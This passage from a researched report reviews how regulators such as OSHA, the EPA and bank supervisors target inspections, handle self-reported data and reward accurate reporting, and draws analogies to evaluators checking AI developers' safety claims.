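| Furniture factory | 600 | 6 | 36 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Nursing home | 800 | 5 | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate, so it would have picked the sawmill. Ranking by expected injuries would put the nursing home first, and ranking by injuries prevented would put the furniture factory first. The low figure for the nursing home has some empirical basis, since Li and Singleton found less evidence of an effect in health services than in manufacturing.

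Johnson and colleagues estimated what OSHA could have achieved under each of the last two rules. They trained statistical models on a random half of the lottery data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 250 times with different halves. The models used several years of injury figures for each workplace, along with its size, industry, age, past complaints and record of paying its bills.

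Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by choosing those where it expected the most injuries. They value the gain at up to $850 million over the decade. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an essay by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers, with no increase in the inspection budget.

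One likely reason the two rules came so close is that inspections reduce injuries by a similar percentage in many workplaces. If every inspection cuts injuries by 9%, an inspection prevents 3.6 injuries at a workplace where 40 are expected and about 0.5 where six are expected, so both rules pick the same workplaces.

Another is that injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. Researchers can compare a forecast of injuries with what happened, and Johnson and colleagues' model explained about two thirds of the variation between workplaces. But nobody can observe the same workplace in the same years with and without an inspection, so estimates of what an inspection would prevent are rougher. On the lists for 2007 to 2010, the rule based on expected injuries did slightly better, though by less than the margin of error.

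Part of the models' gain over OSHA's own rule probably comes from predicting the number of injuries, which is higher at large workplaces, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate. The models also rely less on any single year, which may have been unusually good or bad. A bad record still raises a workplace's predicted injuries, but its size and industry also affect the prediction.

An evaluator choosing between AI developers faces a similar problem. If Birch, the developer with six failed claims, ignores evaluators' findings, retesting it may uncover more errors but lead to fewer corrections than retesting a company that acts on them. Publishing the errors could still help Birch's customers, a benefit with no close counterpart in a factory inspection.

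The models have a drawback for deterrence, because employers can understand a cutoff of 11 injuries per 100 workers but may have no idea why a model selected them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such models raise concerns about transparency and fairness.

### Employers supply the numbers

The motives for suppressing insurance claims also apply to OSHA's injury logs. An employer that leaves injuries out of its log looks safer than it is and is less likely to be inspected. An AI developer that reports its own incidents has much the same incentive to leave some out.

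Researchers check how complete the logs are by comparing them with workers' compensation claims. Most of these comparisons use a yearly survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which takes its figures from the logs. A study in Washington State found that 70% of claims with at least one day away from work appeared in the survey, according to Safety News Alert. The share was 63% at workplaces with fewer than 50 employees and 86% at those with 1,000 or more. It was 77% in manufacturing and 48% in information and finance. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites other studies in which the survey missed between 20% and 70% of cases.

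Compensation claims are incomplete too. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison of the claims with the survey in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that led to lost time, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 injuries appeared in neither, a number that can only be estimated.

If every employer left out the same share of injuries, OSHA's ranking would stay the same, but uneven recording can distort it. Suppose two plants both have a true rate of 10 injuries per 100 workers. One records 86% of its injuries and reports a rate of 8.6, and the other records 63% and reports 6.3. The 2008 cutoff for the secondary list was 7, so only the plant that recorded more of its injuries would be on it.

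A critic made this objection in 2013 in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. He argued that by relying on reported rates alone, OSHA picked many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that were fully compliant, and missed many noncompliant firms whose low rates came from inaccurate records.

Firms can under-record injuries without meaning to. Some have no proper system for tracking injuries, and in large firms a report may get lost between the supervisor and the person who keeps the log. But the Washington researchers also suspected that bonuses for low injury rates encourage under-recording, as does competitive bidding in construction, where clients compare contractors' injury rates.

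The survey that OSHA used for targeting may have been more accurate than the one in these studies. Johnson and colleagues cite a comparison with Minnesota compensation data that found differences but no systematic under-reporting. They also point out that employers record sudden injuries such as amputations quite accurately, but do worse with chronic conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome. OSHA regularly audited a random sample of the survey responses and found little misreporting. But the auditors compared each response with the employer's log, so they would not have caught an injury that the employer had never logged.

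Johnson and colleagues also looked for signs that employers adjusted their figures to avoid inspection. If many had, an unusual number of workplaces would have reported rates just below a cutoff. Neither they nor Li and Singleton found such a cluster. But OSHA set the cutoffs after employers had reported, so employers could hardly have aimed just below them. An employer that wanted to avoid inspection would do better to report a much lower rate, which this test can't detect.

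Inspections might have changed what employers recorded. An employer might keep better records after a visit, or hide injuries to avoid another one. Better records would make inspections look less effective than they were. When Johnson and colleagues left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records, the difference between the drawn workplaces and the others rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. Li and Singleton looked for signs of hidden injuries at workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year. Inspectors issued citations for record-keeping violations at 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it. There is little sign that inspections led employers to hide injuries, although an unrecorded injury is hard for an inspector to find.

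### How OSHA responds to bad records

One of OSHA's responses is to treat a suspiciously good record as a reason to inspect. The early programme already listed some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey. OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025) announced the current version, which applies to workplaces with 20 or more employees outside construction. OSHA may select a workplace for any of four reasons:

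- It had a high injury rate in 2023.
- Its rate rose between 2021 and 2023 and was at least twice the private-sector average.
- Its rate was far below the average for its industry.
- It did not submit its figures for 2023.

A scheme for AI developers could use the last two reasons too. A developer would then gain little by reporting no incidents or by publishing no system card.

Currie, Watson and Trowbridge, in *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance on Site-Specific Targeting Inspections*, note that the 2025 rules last for two years unless OSHA replaces them, so they should apply until May 2027. The rules use three years of data to find workplaces with rising injury rates, but they still select workplaces by reported rates rather than with the kind of model Johnson and colleagues tested.

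OSHA also has sources of information that employers control less. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24, according to *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*. Workers can also complain directly to OSHA. Li and Singleton count 9,037 inspections in the 2015 fiscal year that followed employees' complaints, compared with 16,527 planned ones.

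OSHA forbids employers to punish workers who report injuries. But in a 2018 memorandum, it allowed rewards for low injury rates as long as the scheme does not discourage workers from reporting. That condition is hard to enforce, because a worker who stays quiet to protect a team's bonus leaves no evidence. The Washington researchers suggest auditing injury records and rewarding workers for finding and fixing hazards instead of for low injury rates.

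### Severe violators and exempt workplaces

OSHA runs separate programmes for employers with the best and worst records. The Severe Violator Enforcement Program, which began in 2010, targets employers by their compliance record. At first, it covered those whose violations had involved a death or catastrophe or had exposed workers to severe hazards. Safety+Health's *OSHA cracks down on ‘severe violators’* describes mandatory follow-up inspections, which extend to an employer's other sites if similar hazards may exist there.

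By 2022, the programme included about 500 employers, according to Construction Dive. Doug Parker, then OSHA's head, complained that the criteria "were not reaching employers who were committing repeat willful violations". OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022) set out new criteria covering all hazards and industries, which Parker expected to add 80 to 100 employers a year. These criteria still appear to be in force in 2026.

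An employer can't stay off OSHA's list of severe violators by leaving injuries out of its log, because OSHA bases the list on violations its own inspectors have found. But OSHA can list an employer only after an inspection, and OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Good evidence on whether the programme reduces injuries or further violations also seems to be lacking. OSHA doesn't choose severe violators at random, so researchers have no ready comparison group, and employers with extreme records would probably improve somewhat even without the programme.

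At the other extreme, the Voluntary Protection Programs have since 1982 recognised workplaces with strong safety systems and low injury rates. If OSHA accepts a workplace after a thorough on-site assessment, that workplace becomes exempt from planned inspections, as Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP* explains. OSHA can still inspect after a complaint or a serious accident. It reassesses members every three to five years, according to Jenner & Block's *Recent OSHA Activity Provides Additional Mitigation Opportunities to Employers* (2025).

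The low injury rates of member workplaces are weak evidence that membership makes anyone safer, because OSHA looks for low rates when it admits them. The exemption also removes a chance to learn whether conditions have worsened since the last assessment. It may save OSHA less work than it appears to, since assessing applicants takes staff too. Safety+Health quotes OSHA as admitting that the programme "has stretched OSHA resources" and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems.

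OSHA has nevertheless added to the rewards. Its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on June 16, 2026, requires a member's safety system to have seven elements, including worker participation and coordination with contractors. The old rules required four. J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) reports that the manual also creates an "Elite" level for workplaces with at least 15 consecutive years at Star status and an "Emeritus" level for those with at least 25. The members' association supports the changes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

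When OSHA announced its plans for the programme in 2025, it also said it would incorporate leading indicators, such as how many hazards a workplace finds and fixes before anyone gets hurt. Employers would still supply the figures, but they would get credit for finding problems, whereas a low injury rate can also come from failing to record injuries.

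## Does closer scrutiny of repeat violators improve compliance?

OSHA's inspections reduced injuries, but employers didn't know whether they were on a list, so they had little reason to change their behaviour to stay off it. Pollution control is a better test of whether firms do this, because American regulators tell a plant when they find a serious violation, and the plant can work out what it must fix. In theory, firms comply more once a regulator starts watching them closely, and a large study of American air pollution rules supports this. But the theory also implies that the firms a regulator trusts will often break the rules, and a trial in India found that extra inspections achieve little unless serious penalties follow. There are also signs that some American states avoided recording serious violators.

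### Trusted firms and watched firms

The theory grew out of a puzzle about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces American pollution law together with the states. According to *Regulatory dealing*, firms often comply even though EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offered an explanation. Suppose the regulator inspects a trusted group of firms rarely and a watched group often. It moves a trusted firm to the watched group if it catches the firm violating, and may move a watched firm back if an inspection finds it compliant. A firm then has to consider both this year's fine and which group it will be in next year.

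Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 per period and the fine is 15. Inspectors visit a trusted firm with probability 0.1, and if they catch it violating, they move it to the watched group without a fine. They visit a watched firm with probability 0.5, fine it if it is violating, and return it to the trusted group if it is complying. The firm minimizes its total expected cost, with a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a cost one period later counts for 0.9 of the same cost now.

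One plan is to violate while trusted and comply while watched. Let T be the total expected cost of this plan for a firm that is now trusted, and W the cost for one that is now watched:

T = 0.9 × (0.9 × T + 0.1 × W)

W = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × W)

The trusted firm pays nothing now and has a 10% chance of demotion, while the watched firm pays 10 now and has a 50% chance of promotion. Solving the two equations gives T = 14.1 and W = 29.7. The table shows that the firm can't gain by departing from the plan for a single period, which is enough to make the plan the best one.

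| Firm's group now | Total cost if it complies this period | Total cost if it violates this period |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Watched | 29.7 | 34.2 |

The 34.2, for instance, is an expected fine of 7.5 plus 0.9 times the 29.7 that the firm faces next period, when it will still be watched. Complying costs the watched firm 10, which is more than the expected fine, but it complies because doing so also gives it an even chance of moving to the trusted group, where its costs are 15.6 lower. Economists call this extra deterrence "leverage".

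On average, the firm spends ten periods in the trusted group before an inspector catches it, and two in the watched group before it leaves. So it is watched, and complies, one sixth of the time. The regulator also inspects it in one sixth of all periods on average. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would always be 2.5 and the firm would never comply. Evenly spread inspections would make it comply only if inspectors came in two periods out of three.

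The threat of closer scrutiny can therefore deter violations that the fine alone would not. But every violation in the example happens in the trusted group, which the regulator inspects least. A trusted firm that violates saves 10 and faces a 10% chance of a demotion that would cost it 15.6 next period, which is equivalent to losing only 1.4 today. Cheaper compliance wouldn't solve this, because it would also reduce the cost of being in the watched group. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that a trusted firm complies only if the expected fine within the trusted group exceeds the cost of complying. With inspections in one period out of ten, the fine would have to be above 100.

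This means that a warning of closer checks next time may not be enough to keep a trusted AI developer's claims accurate. If Alder, the developer with the clean record, loses only its place in the trusted group when a claim turns out to be false, it may decide that careful testing isn't worthwhile.

### How hard should it be to get out?

In the example, one clean inspection is enough for promotion. A stricter regulator could promote only some of the firms that pass. If a clean inspection led to promotion half the time, the firm would stay in the watched group longer and comply 29% of the time instead of 17%. If it led to promotion 15% of the time, the firm would comply 57% of the time, but the regulator would have to inspect it about twice as often as in the original example. At 10%, the firm would violate in every period, because complying until promotion would cost it 80.9 and paying fines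 forever would cost 75. The regulator would then have to keep inspecting it indefinitely.

Compliance costs also differ between firms. With automatic promotion, a firm would comply while watched if compliance cost it less than about 25 per period, and would never comply if it cost more. A regulator usually doesn't know these costs, so it can't tell how strict it can be before firms stop complying. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results don't always hold when the regulator lacks this information. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* suggests also considering whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology, which would encourage adoption and increase deterrence.

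Mistakes by inspectors are another reason to give firms a way out of closer scrutiny. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier proposal for a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes record a violation at a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Something similar could happen to AI developers if an evaluator counted every small difference between a rerun and a published score as a failed claim.

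Cason and Gangadharan tested the two-group model on 114 students, who each decided 61 times whether to comply and earned more money if they chose well. In the version closest to the example above, complying cost 200, the expected fine in the watched group was 150, and a clean inspection led to promotion 90% of the time. Under the model, students should always have violated while trusted and never while watched. They violated 89% of the time while trusted and 37% while watched.

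Under the model, the students should have stopped complying altogether when the chance of promotion fell to 10%, but violations in the watched group rose only to 49%. Cason and Gangadharan explain this difference by assuming that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. Large companies may follow the model more closely than students do because they can pay someone to calculate their best strategy. But they also have reputations to protect, which the model leaves out.

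### EPA's high priority violators

In practice, EPA can place a plant in a watched group by giving it high priority violator status for especially serious or repeated violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The status brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problems. To lose it, a plant must resolve all its outstanding violations, including minor ones that would not have led to the status on their own.

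*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes how regulators increased their scrutiny of an oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, someone at the refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. Regulators designated the refinery a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a small release, similar to some it had before the leak, and regulators fined it twice as much as they otherwise would have. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013 after it made two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

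Blundell and colleagues studied 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013, with one record per plant for each quarter. The records show how steeply scrutiny rises with a plant's status:

| In an average quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
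| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

These differences alone can't show whether scrutiny works. High priority violators may have more new violations because they are worse plants, or because inspectors visit them more often. They may invest more because their problems are bigger.

To separate these effects, Blundell and colleagues built a model of how a plant decides when to invest. Each quarter, the regulator may inspect the plant, fine it or change its status. A plant that is out of compliance then chooses whether to pay for better pollution control, which makes a return to compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Like Harrington's firm, the plant tries to keep its total future costs low, including those from investment, inspections, violations, fines and the status itself. The researchers then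 looked for the costs that best explained when real plants had invested, allowing them to differ between plants.

Blundell and colleagues estimate that, for about 96% of plants, an investment was as costly as paying $218,000 to $450,000 in fines. A high priority violator paid far less than that in an average year, so plants probably had other reasons to want to lose the status, and publicity may have been one. EPA kept a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Blundell and colleagues recount that reporters obtained and published the list, and that local politicians and environmental groups then gave the plants on it more attention.

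### What would happen without escalation?

Blundell and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate a system in which regular and high-priority violators pay the same fines and high-priority status carries no cost of its own. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rises by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter. The share of plants with high-priority status rises from 1.4% to 30.8%, and inspections more than double. To keep damage at its current level under this system, the regulator would have to raise average fines by 519%, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

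The reason is similar to the one in Harrington's example. Regulators dislike imposing large fines, and they face legal caps, political pressure and the risk of bankrupting a plant. If they save large fines for plants that fail to fix their problems, the threat can persuade many plants to invest in fixes before they have to pay.

These results come from a fitted model, and EPA never stopped escalating, so nobody knows how closely the simulations match what would have happened. The standard error on the $4.04 million is $1.19 million, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. The result also depends heavily on how the model treats differences between plants. A 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues included a second version of the model that assumed all plants had the same costs. In that version, ending escalation raised damage by about 21%, compared with 167% in the draft's main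 version, which allowed costs to differ. The main version fits the timing of investments better, so its estimate deserves more weight, but the large gap between the two suggests caution about the exact figure.

The simulations also provide less evidence about inspections than the study's title suggests. They change fines and the cost of high priority violator status, but inspectors still visit these violators more often than other plants. The 164% therefore estimates the effect of escalating penalties, not the effect of closer inspection alone. An AI evaluator that can retest models but can't penalize developers shouldn't expect a benefit of this size.

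More escalation might not help much either. When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines for high priority violators, damage fell by only 3.3%.

The study's reliance on official records is another limitation. Blundell and colleagues treat plants' own compliance reports as accurate, reasoning that the expected penalty for deceiving a regulator is much higher than for the violation itself. They also count a plant as compliant if its inspection is overdue and nothing suggests a violation. Both choices are common in this field, but they mean the study can't show whether escalation leads plants to hide violations.

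### More inspections in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on pollution inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to run an experiment on 960 industrial plants. Inspectors visited about half of the plants, chosen at random, at least as often as the rules required. They visited the rest as usual, which was often less than the rules required.

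Inspectors visited the selected plants more than twice as often as the others, and the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution limits. But it was no more likely to find plants emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. The selected plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

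This was not a test of Harrington's scheme, because the extra inspections went to plants regardless of their records. But it does suggest that inspections achieve little when plants don't expect them to lead to anything expensive. The same is true in Harrington's model. If the fine in the worked example were zero, the firm would never comply in either group.

The results also give some support to targeting. The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, and it often chose those it suspected of extreme pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an extra inspection cost a plant about half as much, on average, as an ordinary inspection, because the extra inspections were less likely to reach the worst polluters. But the regulator also relied on complaints and local knowledge, so its success doesn't show that past violations alone would be a good guide.

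OSHA's randomly chosen inspections reduced injuries even though its fines are usually modest, possibly because injuries are expensive for employers too, so they gain from fixing hazards. In contrast, most of the harm from a factory's smoke falls on other people. An AI developer's false safety claim could be more like the smoke if customers and the public bear most of the harm.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

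In Harrington's model, a firm knows how likely an inspection is but not when it will happen. Real monitoring is sometimes more predictable. Many American air monitors run only every third or sixth day, and the EPA used to publish the schedule in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to study air pollution near monitors that run only one day in six. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. The gap was larger when pollution was high and the area risked breaking federal limits. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so officials may have helped to reduce pollution on those days.

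The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later found larger gaps. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that fine particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors scheduled to run one day in three were offline, and about 4% higher when monitors that normally run every day were offline. The evaluation did not find proof of deliberate cheating at any site, and some of the gap could have an innocent cause, such as monitors breaking down more often in smoky weather.

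But both companies and local officials have a motive to cheat. If an area fails to meet the limits, its government must draw up a plan to clean the air, which can force plants to install costly equipment. For sites where the air was worse while the monitor was offline, the Inspector General's staff added the missing pollution to the record. At 18% of these sites, the area went from meeting the limits to failing them. *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* (Reilly, 2025) reports that companies also had the opportunity to cheat, because they could use the published calendar to see when monitors would be running and adjust their emissions to match.

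EPA did not publish the 2025 monitoring calendar and has agreed to keep later ones private, according to Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). This makes it harder for companies to time their emissions around the schedule, but state and local agencies still know it because they run the monitors. EPA also agreed to screen for suspicious sites by comparing their results with other measurements, such as satellite data.

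A developer's track record can only be as reliable as the checks behind it. If Birch, the developer with six failed claims, knows which tests an evaluator will rerun, it can improve its record by taking more care over only those tests.

### Performance Track

EPA also tried relaxing its oversight of firms with good records. In 2000, it launched the National Environmental Performance Track for facilities that had a good compliance record, ran a formal system for managing their environmental effects, and promised improvements beyond what the law required. In return, members got public recognition, a low priority for routine inspections and, in some cases, lighter reporting duties. The programme grew to more than 500 members before EPA closed it in 2009.

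Members often fell short of the improvements they had promised. In 2007, EPA's Inspector General found that only two of the 30 members it examined had met all their commitments. Many of the others had made some progress, and missing a commitment was not a violation, because the commitments went beyond the law. But the programme depended on members being unusually good performers, and it had trouble showing that they were. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found little sign that members performed better than similar facilities outside the programme. Members stood out more for their willingness to engage with regulators and the public.

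One reason may be that good performance wasn't the only motive for joining. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied an earlier voluntary programme for reducing toxic emissions, point out that firms may take part in such programmes to reduce costly inspections and enforcement. A facility with something to hide would value that benefit more than other facilities would.

Harrington's model suggests that Performance Track could have led its members to pollute more, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. Nobody assigned facilities to the programme at random. Official records are also inconclusive because inspectors find fewer violations at facilities they rarely visit, so a member could have kept its good record either by complying or because nobody checked.

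### Keeping violators off the list

State agencies handle much of the enforcement of the Clean Air Act. They inspect plants, decide whether a violation is serious enough for the list, and report it to EPA. Listing a plant creates work for the agency, which has to meet deadlines and explain its handling of the case to federal officials. An agency that would rather settle quietly with a local employer therefore has a reason not to list the plant.

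Federal auditors found in the 1990s that states often failed to report serious violators. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Report on OECA's Oversight of Regional and State Air Enforcement Programs* (1998) draws on audits in six states and describes "fundamental weaknesses" in how they identified and reported "significant violators", as EPA then called them, partly because some states did not want to report them. The office's *Validation of Air Enforcement Data Reported to EPA* says that Pennsylvania's unreported cases included facilities built without permits, and that EPA generally knew the state wasn't reporting. The office also audited Washington State because EPA headquarters suspected that states were under-reporting.

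EPA introduced the term "high priority violator" in its 1998 policy, partly to make clear that the list was for deciding which violations should get the most scrutiny. But *Prime Suspects*, a report by the environmental advocacy group EWG, counted 560 high priority violators that inspectors had not visited in the two years to October 1999. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Oversight and Policy for High Priority Violations of Clean Air Act* (2009) found that regulators were still slow to deal with listed plants because EPA's regional offices and the states did not follow the policy.

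These audits are good evidence that states under-reported serious violators, but weaker evidence about why. Agencies may have lacked staff or disagreed with EPA about which violations were serious. But when EPA revised its policy, it seemed to think that the consequences of listing contributed to under-reporting. The revised policy, *Timely and Appropriate Enforcement Response to High Priority Violations* (2014), says that agencies should not hold back from identifying a violation for fear of having to bring a formal enforcement action.

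The 2014 policy made a listing easier to reverse. A state and EPA can now agree to remove a violation if the evidence turns out to be weak, or if the violation has ended, poses no identifiable threat to the public and isn't worth the cost of federal oversight. EPA also cut the general categories of high priority violation from ten to six. These changes may encourage agencies to report more, but they also make it easier for an agency to drop a case it would rather not pursue. The policy was still on EPA's list of air enforcement policies in 2026.

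There is less evidence about whether plants themselves hide violations to avoid the status. They have a motive to, although EPA offers lower penalties to companies that find and disclose their own violations. The 2014 policy also reduces what a plant can gain from poor records, because it treats failures in monitoring, record-keeping or reporting as high priority violations if they substantially interfere with enforcement. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a company that kept no usable records of its safety tests would face the same scrutiny as one whose claims had failed.

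## Can a regulator reward accurate self-assessment?

When a bad report brings higher premiums or more inspections, firms have a reason to suppress claims or leave injuries out of their logs. A regulator can weaken this motive by judging firms on how accurate their reports are instead of how bad the news is. Bank supervisors do this by comparing banks' forecasts of trading losses with their actual losses. Environmental and aviation regulators reduce penalties for people and firms that report their own violations. These schemes have had some success, but banks seem to have understated their risks when capital was short. A trial in India also shows how false routine reports can be when nobody rechecks them.

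### Scoring a bank's forecasts

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The riskier its trades, the more capital it needs. Large banks may calculate the risk with their own models if their supervisor approves, so they have a reason to understate it. Supervisors therefore check the models by backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened.

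The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities write into their own rules. The test dates from its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and the current version is in its *Internal models approach*. Every day, the bank predicts a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If it predicts $10 million and loses $12 million, it has a breach. Supervisors count the breaches over 250 trading days, about a year, and use the count to set a multiplier. In simplified form, the capital a bank needs is its own risk estimate times this multiplier.

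| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model.

The test scores only a bank's accuracy record, not its outcome record. A bank that predicts a loss of $100 million and loses $90 million does not breach the test, while one that predicts $1 million and loses $2 million does. A bank can therefore take large risks and lose large sums without failing, as long as it warned its supervisor.

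The rules also make it hard to hide a breach. Fees from customers could mask a trading loss, so the bank calculates each day's result twice, once as it happened and once as if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The supervisor uses whichever version gives more breaches over the year. A day with missing figures counts as a breach, so a bank gains nothing by failing to report. The bank must also explain every breach in writing.

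Even an accurate model will sometimes fail. It should have 2.5 breaches in 250 days on average, but it has a 10.8% chance of five or more. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds for accurate and inaccurate models, from which the following table follows:

| How often losses really exceed the prediction | Chance of 5 or more breaches | Chance of 10 or more breaches |
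|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 (accurate) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 days in 100 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 days in 100 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 5 days in 100 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more breaches, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. If they waited for ten, they would accept 97% of the models whose losses exceed the prediction twice as often as they should. No single cutoff avoids both errors, so the committee created the amber zone, where a bank can present more evidence about its model before the supervisor acts. These error rates are calculated as if each day were independent of the others. In a financial crisis bad days come together, and a model that is accurate over ten years may have most of its breaches in a single year.

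The multipliers are about the size needed to correct the bank's error. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the prediction on 2 days in 100. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its predictions by about 13% for losses to exceed them on only 1 day in 100. The multiplier for five breaches, 1.70, is 13% more than the starting multiplier of 1.50. For ten breaches, the same calculation gives an increase of a third, which matches the rise in the multiplier from 1.50 to 2.00.

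A correction of this size takes back what the bank gained by understating its risk but hardly punishes it. Suppose a bank understates its risk by 20%. On the same assumption, it should have about eight breaches a year, which raise its multiplier to 1.88. The bank then holds 0.8 × 1.88 = 1.50 times its true risk, the same as an honest bank. But until the breaches accumulated, it held 20% less. If the test deters banks from understating risk, it must do so mainly through the supervisor's extra questions and the threat of losing the model.

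### Banks that were short of capital

That may not be enough for a bank in trouble, which needs to save capital now and may not mind a higher requirement next year. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, looked for such under-reporting at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

The banks' forecasts were too cautious in quiet years and much too optimistic in the financial crisis. Accurate models should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. These errors largely offset each other, so the overall average of 0.54 made the forecasts seem accurate.

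Begley and colleagues then asked whether breaches followed a fall in a bank's equity (its own capital). When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. The estimate adjusts for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected them all. Riskier trading can't easily explain the result. A bank that takes more risk and reports it honestly raises its prediction, so it should still have a breach on one day in 100.

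On some simplifying assumptions, the extra breaches correspond to understating risk by about 20%. In 2008, the capital requirement for trading risk equaled about 4% of an average bank's core capital, or half of its dividends. Saving a fifth of that is modest, but it would help a bank that could hardly raise money elsewhere. Begley and colleagues also found that the predictions of banks with low equity responded less to recent market swings, which suggests these banks may have chosen calmer assumptions.

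A more innocent explanation is that the banks hit hardest by the crisis also had the worst models. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with three or fewer breaches in the past three quarters could expect to stay in the green zone, so it had good reason to avoid another breach. A bank with four to eight could already expect to be in the amber zone, so it had less to lose from another one. Banks in the amber group averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 in the green group. Among banks closer to the boundary, the figures were 2.48 and 0.50.

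This result is suggestive but uncertain, because only 24 of the 445 observations were in the amber group and a bank with more past breaches may simply have a worse model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality should not jump at the boundary, which is reasonable, but 24 observations are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. If they are right, supervisors have a problem, because a bank that already expects closer scrutiny has less reason to be careful.

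Evidence from ordinary lending supports this. Several banks often lend jointly to one company, and each estimates the risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners in the same group of lenders. The banks were assessing the same borrowers, so differences in borrower quality can't explain the gap. Supervisors can also use such comparisons to check forecasts before they learn whether a borrower will repay, which may take years.

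The problem was worst when supervisors most needed accurate figures. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a fall of one standard deviation in equity was associated with about 4.4 more breaches, though this estimate may be unreliable because it comes from a single quarter.

### Why a confession should cost less

A factory can conceal an illegal discharge for years, much longer than a bank can easily conceal a trading loss, so the regulator may want the factory to confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the penalty should be for those who confess.

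Suppose that the regulator inspects a firm with probability p and imposes a penalty s if it finds a violation. A firm that hides a violation expects to pay p × s. If it can report the violation and pay r instead, it will do so as long as

r ≤ p × s

With an inspection probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 100, a firm that hides a violation pays 10 on average. If the penalty for a reported violation is also 10, or slightly less, the firm will report. The lower penalty doesn't encourage violations, because a firm considering one expects to pay about 10 whether or not it reports the violation.

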